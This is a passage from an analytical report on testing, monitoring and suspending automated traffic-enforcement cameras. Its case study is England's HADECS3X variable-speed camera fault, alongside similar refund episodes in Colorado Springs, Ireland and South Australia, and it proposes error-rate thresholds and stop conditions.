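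| Street test | A test car gets the right result on every stretch of kerb with its own rule |
| Groups | Innocent people in no group face more than twice the average risk |
| Abuse | Every forbidden action fails, and no attempt goes unnoticed for more than a day |
| Appeals | Reviewers cancel all 60 planted wrongful penalties within 14 days |
| Warning period | 60 days with no change to the rule, map or software |

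One error in 475 cases shows that fewer than 1% of penalties are wrong, which for this system means at most two a day. At New York's scale, 1% would allow 400 wrong penalties a day, so a larger system needs a stricter standard. Heavier penalties also need a stricter standard. For driving bans, 0.1% might be a reasonable limit, and the agency would have to check at least 3,000 cases to show that the system meets it.

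Existing legal duties cover parts of pre-deployment testing. In Britain, the government must approve a type of speed camera before courts accept its measurements as evidence. This approval tests the device, but it can't cover a map or a start date that a city enters later. The GDPR requires an organisation to assess the impact on people's rights before any processing that is likely to put them at high risk, and to consult the data protection authority if it can't reduce that risk. The GDPR doesn't set a maximum share of wrong penalties. In Massachusetts, the MBTA's bus camera regulation, *703 CMR 6.00*, has separate sections on appeals, reporting and privacy, but none on testing. An agency could follow all of these rules without measuring how many people it would wrongly fine.

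Somebody must also be able to refuse the launch, preferably a city auditor or a road-safety regulator with its own technical staff. It shouldn't be the supplier, the project manager or the department that receives the fines, since each of them loses something from a delay. The software could require a code from whoever has this power before it sends the first real penalty.

The main objection is that if the cameras prevent crashes, delaying them leads to more deaths. An auditor who is blamed for wrongful fines but not for crashes the cameras would have prevented may keep asking for more tests. The auditor should therefore have a deadline, say 30 days, and if the system fails, should have to name the condition it failed. The city can send warning letters in the meantime, which may slow some drivers down. The city council can still overrule the auditor by a public vote and launch a system that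 failed, but the motion must state the expected number of wrongful fines.

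## Monitoring after launch and deciding when to switch off

A system that passes every test before launch can still start penalising innocent people years later if somebody updates the software, replaces a sign or changes the rule. In England, an upgrade to motorway speed cameras that began in 2019 led to mistakes that continued until October 2025.

### England's variable speed limits

On parts of England's motorways and major A-roads, electronic signs raise and lower the speed limit to suit the traffic. National Highways, the government company that runs these roads, supplies the cameras, and the police decide whom to prosecute. The HADECS3X cameras have to measure each car's speed and compare it with the limit the sign was showing at that moment. After an upgrade, the cameras measured speed as before, but some were occasionally out of sync with the signs.

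In *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Lightwood described two consequences of cameras and signs changing limits at different times. Some drivers did not get enough time to react to a new limit, and the cameras recorded others as speeding after the limit had changed. If a sign goes from 50 to 60 mph and the camera updates four seconds late, a driver who passes at 58 in those four seconds is obeying the sign, but the camera still compares her speed with 50. When a limit drops, the camera should wait before enforcing the new limit so that drivers have time to slow down. The law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* gives this grace period as ten seconds. If the camera starts counting four seconds before the sign changes, drivers get only six.

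Poor timing can also let people avoid penalties. AutoSpies' *UK Dismantles Errant Speed Cameras After Issuing Over 2,600 Bogus Tickets* (2026), a repost of an Auto Express article, mentions a programmed delay of 17.33 seconds between signs and cameras, which may have spared drivers who were still speeding just after a limit dropped.

Most of the dates below come from Lightwood. For the events of January 2025 and November 2026, *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026) quotes the official review and a later ministerial statement. It is a post on a blog that is very critical of National Highways.

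| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | National Highways begins upgrading the cameras |
| January 2025 | National Highways first hears of a problem |
| 10 September 2025 | It tells the transport department about a fault on the M5, after a driver challenged a speeding case |
| 13 October 2025 | It tells ministers that the fault is national |
| 17 October 2025 | It has the supplier stop sending data from the cameras to the police |
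| 15 and 16 December 2025 | National Highways and the government tell the public |
| 17 November 2026 | The government publishes the review and reveals a possible further fault; the Home Office is revoking the cameras' approval |

Lightwood's account to Parliament began in September, so it left out the eight months in which National Highways already knew something was wrong. The company counted about 2,650 times since 2021 that a camera had wrongly recorded a car as speeding, or between one and two a day. At that rate, another 400 to 500 would have happened between January and 17 October 2025, about 60 of them after the company had told the department.

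The police don't act on every activation, so fewer drivers were wrongly fined than these counts suggest, and the phrase "bogus tickets" in AutoSpies' headline is an exaggeration.

### Why correct cases fell too

The cameras recorded about 6 million activations over the same period, so roughly 0.04% were wrong. Yet the National Police Chiefs' Council told every affected force to cancel the cases in progress, whether or not the fault had affected them. Lightwood reported that tens of thousands of people had their speed awareness courses cancelled, and that the police were dropping thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions. At the average error rate, about 13 in every 30,000 of those cases would have been wrong.

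National Highways had already given the police data on the affected cases, so the police could have cancelled only those. They probably went further because the list depended on the company's understanding of the fault, which was still incomplete. The company had not finished checking the years before 2021, and any defendant could have asked how the prosecution knew that the camera had the right limit that day. Later testing supported this caution. By November 2026, "extensive technical and operational testing" had found another possible fault from the same upgrade, which a list based on the original fault might well have missed.

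The mass cancellation applied to cases still in progress, so a guilty driver who paid at once may have kept the penalty points while another who stalled went unpunished for driving at the same speed.

The Home Office then revoked the cameras' type approval, the certification that courts require before they accept a camera's measurements. This in effect makes the cameras unusable for catching speeding drivers, according to *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* (Jervis, 2026). National Highways is ending its contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility.

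Neither type approval nor regular calibration had caught the fault. Avon and Somerset Police's *M4/M5 Smart HADECS3X Speed* lists calibration certificates for cameras of this model from 2021/22 to 2025/26, the years in which the errors happened. A typical certificate, which Redflex (2023) issued for a camera on the M1, covers the radar's calibration and the timing of a secondary check on the speed. A camera can pass these checks and still compare an accurate speed with the wrong limit. Annual calibration should therefore repeat the pre-launch test of driving past the camera as the speed limit sign changes.

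### The Westall review

In January 2026 the transport secretary appointed Tracey Westall, a non-executive director of the Department for Transport, to investigate. According to Ames, her review found ten missed opportunities to bring the problem under control between the first report and the public announcement.

The review gives eight reasons for the slow response. National Highways made little use of data, made wrong assumptions about the cause and the scale, and did not hear some of the people it should have. It acted slowly and without clear ownership, and it failed to follow its own procedures, including those for a crisis. Its leaders were not visible enough, it communicated poorly with other organisations, and it had limited strategic understanding of the technology. The review concludes that senior leaders did not take ownership "as swiftly and decisively as" they should have.

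Most of these failings have little to do with cameras, but the wrong assumption about scale was easy to make. The 2,650 errors were spread over 22 police force areas, or about 120 each, some 25 a year. If roughly the same share of drivers contested their cases as in Suffolk County's school-bus scheme, about 7%, each force would have seen about two challenges a year that blamed the sign. No force had enough cases to notice a pattern, and the data that could have settled the question belonged to National Highways.

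The terms of the Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026) ruled out blaming individuals, which probably made staff more willing to talk. But they covered National Highways and its suppliers, not the department's own decision to keep the fault from the public, and the reviewer was one of the department's directors. A state auditor would have been more independent. Ames quotes a Daily Mail report that ministers had the review from July, four months before they published it.

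### Colorado Springs, Ireland and South Australia

Three other places had to undo camera penalties in 2026. One was Colorado Springs, which charged drivers twice after a software update. An update can cause errors in the penalty stage even if it doesn't change how the system detects speeding, so the tests after an update have to cover every step through payment. Comparing each evening's charges with that day's tickets would reveal a double charge within a day.

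Cunningham (2026), in *C&AG*, reported that Ireland's state auditor found more than 2,700 speeding offences were invalid after faults with two static cameras. The authorities removed penalty points, and the invalid fines came to hundreds of thousands of euros. These two cameras did as much damage as England's 154. Checking each device, including its calibration, is the natural defence against such faults.

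South Australia withdrew about 8,000 fines. A withdrawal on that scale can happen even when the camera is accurate, because an authority that has missed a legal condition for using its evidence may have to drop every case. The disputed speed limits on the A20 also suggest this. The system can store the expiry date of each certificate and order and stop the camera when one runs out, which would help the lawyer who rechecks the paperwork.

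### What to measure

Ireland's two cameras recorded an average of more than 1,350 invalid offences each, though not all of these were necessarily wrong. England's affected cameras averaged about 17 wrong activations each over more than four years. Because of this difference, counting successful appeals for each camera has a good chance of revealing a fault like the Irish one but would almost certainly miss the English one.

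For the count by camera, the authority has to decide how big a jump is worth investigating. Suppose each of 154 cameras normally averages four successful appeals a month, which arrive independently. A camera that is working properly has about a 0.8% chance of getting ten or more in a month, so an alarm set at ten would produce more than one false alarm a month across all the cameras. An alarm set at 12 would produce one only about every seven months. The higher setting will miss a small rise, but it is better because staff soon ignore an alarm that gives a false warning every few weeks.

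To find a fault like England's, the authority has to group cases by circumstances instead of location. There, it would have been useful to group them by the time since the limit last changed. If each camera records one speeding car an hour on average, then the first ten seconds after each of 10,000 limit increases should produce about 28 recorded cars in total. The number should probably be lower, since the higher limit has just made more speeds legal, though busier traffic may raise it a little. If the cameras record 150, engineers should suspect the cameras first. This check doesn't depend on anyone appealing. National Highways counted its errors afterwards, so it must already have had much of the data.

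The same idea works for other rules. A bus-lane system can count tickets in the first and last minutes of the lane's operating hours, near the ends of the lane, and on the day after a permit expires. A platform can compare removals by language, or in the week after it changes a policy. The authority should also compare counts by software version. If it installs an update on ten cameras two weeks before the rest, and those ten record 40% more speeding than similar cameras nearby, it has found a problem while only ten cameras are affected.

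Repeat penalties to one person need a separate alert because they may come from a mistake that nobody has corrected, although some people do break a rule every day. Gary Allette, for example, received 13 tickets in under a month for a number plate that belongs to a bus. An alert could hold any notice to someone who has recently won an appeal until a person has looked at it.

All of these measures can miss an error that nobody contests and that is spread evenly across cameras, times and people. A monthly audit of randomly selected penalties, by people who can't see the system's verdict, can catch such errors. The sample size is calculated the same way as for the shadow run before launch. Auditors need the sign's log as well as the photograph, because the photograph alone can't reveal a wrong limit.

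### Updates and complaints

Each update should be tested on every test case written from the specification, plus a new one for every mistake found since launch. England's set would now include a car travelling at 58 mph just after the sign changes from 50 to 60. The contract can require the supplier to announce every change, including ones it considers trivial. The software that issues penalties can also enforce this by rejecting any case from a version not on the authority's approved list.

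The fix for the English cameras is an argument for patience. National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) suggested that the problem would soon be over. Ten months later, Ames (2026), in *Speed camera go-slow continues*, mocked ministers who still couldn't give a date, and quoted a minister's answer that the solution was "undergoing thorough testing". The announcement had clearly been premature, but the testing apparently uncovered the possible further fault, and a quick rollout might have put those cameras back into use with it.

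Complaints also have to reach someone who can read the logs. Appeals staff usually ask whether the driver should pay, while an engineer would ask what could make the system produce the record. Whenever a driver claims that the sign showed a different limit, appeals staff should send the case number to an engineer, who should reply with the sign's log within, say, five working days. The organisations involved need a shared list of these claims. If three similar claims come from different places, someone should open an investigation without waiting for the appeals to finish.

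Most of those claims will be wrong, because a guilty driver would also say "the sign said 60". They should still be checked, so the check needs to be quick. If the system stores the sign's log next to each photograph, the engineer can check a claim in a few minutes.

### Who can stop it, and when

One named person, with a deputy for nights and holidays, should be able to stop penalties without asking the supplier, the finance department or a minister. In England, National Highways had the data transfer paused within four days of telling ministers that the fault was national, but by then nine months had passed since the first report.

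It is easier to stop early if stopping does little harm. The system can keep recording while it holds its notices. Police in England have 14 days to send a notice, so a pause of a few days loses no cases, and the notices can still go out if the alarm proves false. A pause of a month loses most cases. The person in charge should therefore hold the notices before there is proof of a fault, and then has about a week to find out what is wrong.

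The authority should write the conditions for stopping before launch, because after launch everyone involved will have reasons to call a fault minor. These are one set, with invented numbers, for a city's camera system:

| Signal | What stops | What must happen before a restart |
|---|---|---|
| One confirmed error in a coded limit, map or date | Penalties from every camera that shares the software or the entry | Engineers find the cause and every affected case |
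| 12 successful appeals in a month at one camera, where four is normal | That camera | Someone tests it on the street |
| Four or more wrong penalties in the monthly random 475 | All penalties | A new sample passes |
| Two charges for one breach | The second charge, plus the latest update if it happens again | The payment tests pass |
| A certificate, approval or traffic order runs out | Every camera that depends on it | A lawyer confirms the new document and cancels penalties from the gap |
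| The sign log and the camera log disagree | Penalties near that sign | The clocks agree through repeated changes of limit |

The condition in the top row is deliberately strict because a wrong entry in the code will repeat the same mistake until somebody changes it, whereas a reviewer who mistakes a pen for a phone has made only one. In the random audit, a system that gets one penalty in a thousand wrong would almost never reach four errors in a month, but one that gets one in a hundred wrong would do so in about 70% of months.

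If a fault is confirmed after a system is switched off, refunds should go out automatically. England came fairly close to this. The official guidance, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, promised that the police would contact the people affected, who would get their money back and have their points removed without having to do anything. People had to pursue other losses themselves. According to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 21st January 2026* (2026), Lord Hendy, a transport minister, told the House of Lords that people with evidence of costs, such as those from losing a licence, could contact National Highways.

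### The cost of switching off

If speed cameras prevent crashes, as most of the evidence indicates, switching them off may kill people. The number of deaths is hard to estimate for these cameras. RAC Foundation's *Effectiveness of average speed cameras* reports a 36% fall in fatal and serious collisions, but only for average-speed cameras. Ames points out that the English cameras can also catch drivers who ignore a red X, the signal that closes a lane, for example because a car has broken down in it. If the cameras can no longer provide evidence against those drivers, the danger goes beyond speeding.

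Suppose, for illustration, that the affected cameras prevent four serious crashes a year. At the old error rate, they also produce about 600 wrong activations a year, or 150 for each crash they prevent. Many people would accept that trade, because the authority can refund a fine but can't undo a crash. The trade looks worse if some of the wrongly fined drivers lose a licence or a job, and worse still if nobody tells them the camera was wrong.

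An authority can usually suspend part of its enforcement rather than all of it. England's known fault occurred only around changes of speed limit. If a sign changes 20 times a day and the system drops every case within a minute before or after a change, it loses 40 minutes of enforcement a day, or just under 3%. The true loss would be larger, because limits change most when roads are busy. Dropping only these cases works only if the authority understands the fault, and the possible further fault suggests that National Highways did not fully understand it. Where the cause is uncertain, the cameras can keep measuring while the authority sends letters that carry no penalty and officers enforce the limit in person.

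The British government relied on that last option. Lightwood promised more patrols and pointed to mobile cameras and average-speed sites. Highways News' *Thames Valley Police comment on National Highways camera issues* confirms that the police decided to pause enforcement that relied on data from the affected cameras.

The more controversial decision was not to tell the public that the cameras' data was not reaching the police for 59 days, from 17 October to 15 December. Lightwood explained that, after a safety assessment by National Highways, the government did not want to undermine confidence in enforcement and affect how people drove before a solution was ready. The statement includes no figures from that assessment. The reasoning has some merit, because drivers who believe a camera works will slow down even if it can't fine them, and the cameras weren't creating new wrongful penalties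 during that period.

But the silence harmed people whom the cameras had already wronged. Anyone banned from driving because of a faulty record stayed banned, and others may have pleaded guilty or paid higher insurance premiums in the meantime. The government justified the wait by saying that a solution would be ready, but eleven months after the announcement there was still no working fix.

By November 2026 the government had moved to a much stricter position. AutoSpies quotes Justin Madders, the roads minister, as refusing to accept even "a hypothetical risk" that some drivers could face a wrongful prosecution. Taken literally, that standard would rule out every speed camera and every police officer. A better reason for revoking the approval is that nobody could say how often the possible further fault occurred. Without that rate, an authority cannot weigh the errors against the crashes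 prevented, as it could with a known error rate of 0.04%.

An authority can defensibly keep a pause in penalties secret for a limited time if it has announced that policy in advance. It could publish a rule that lets it pause penalties for up to 28 days without saying so, but then requires it to report the pause and its cause. Even though some of them will tell the press, people who are banned from driving or awaiting trial because of the suspect records should be an exception to the rule and be told within days.
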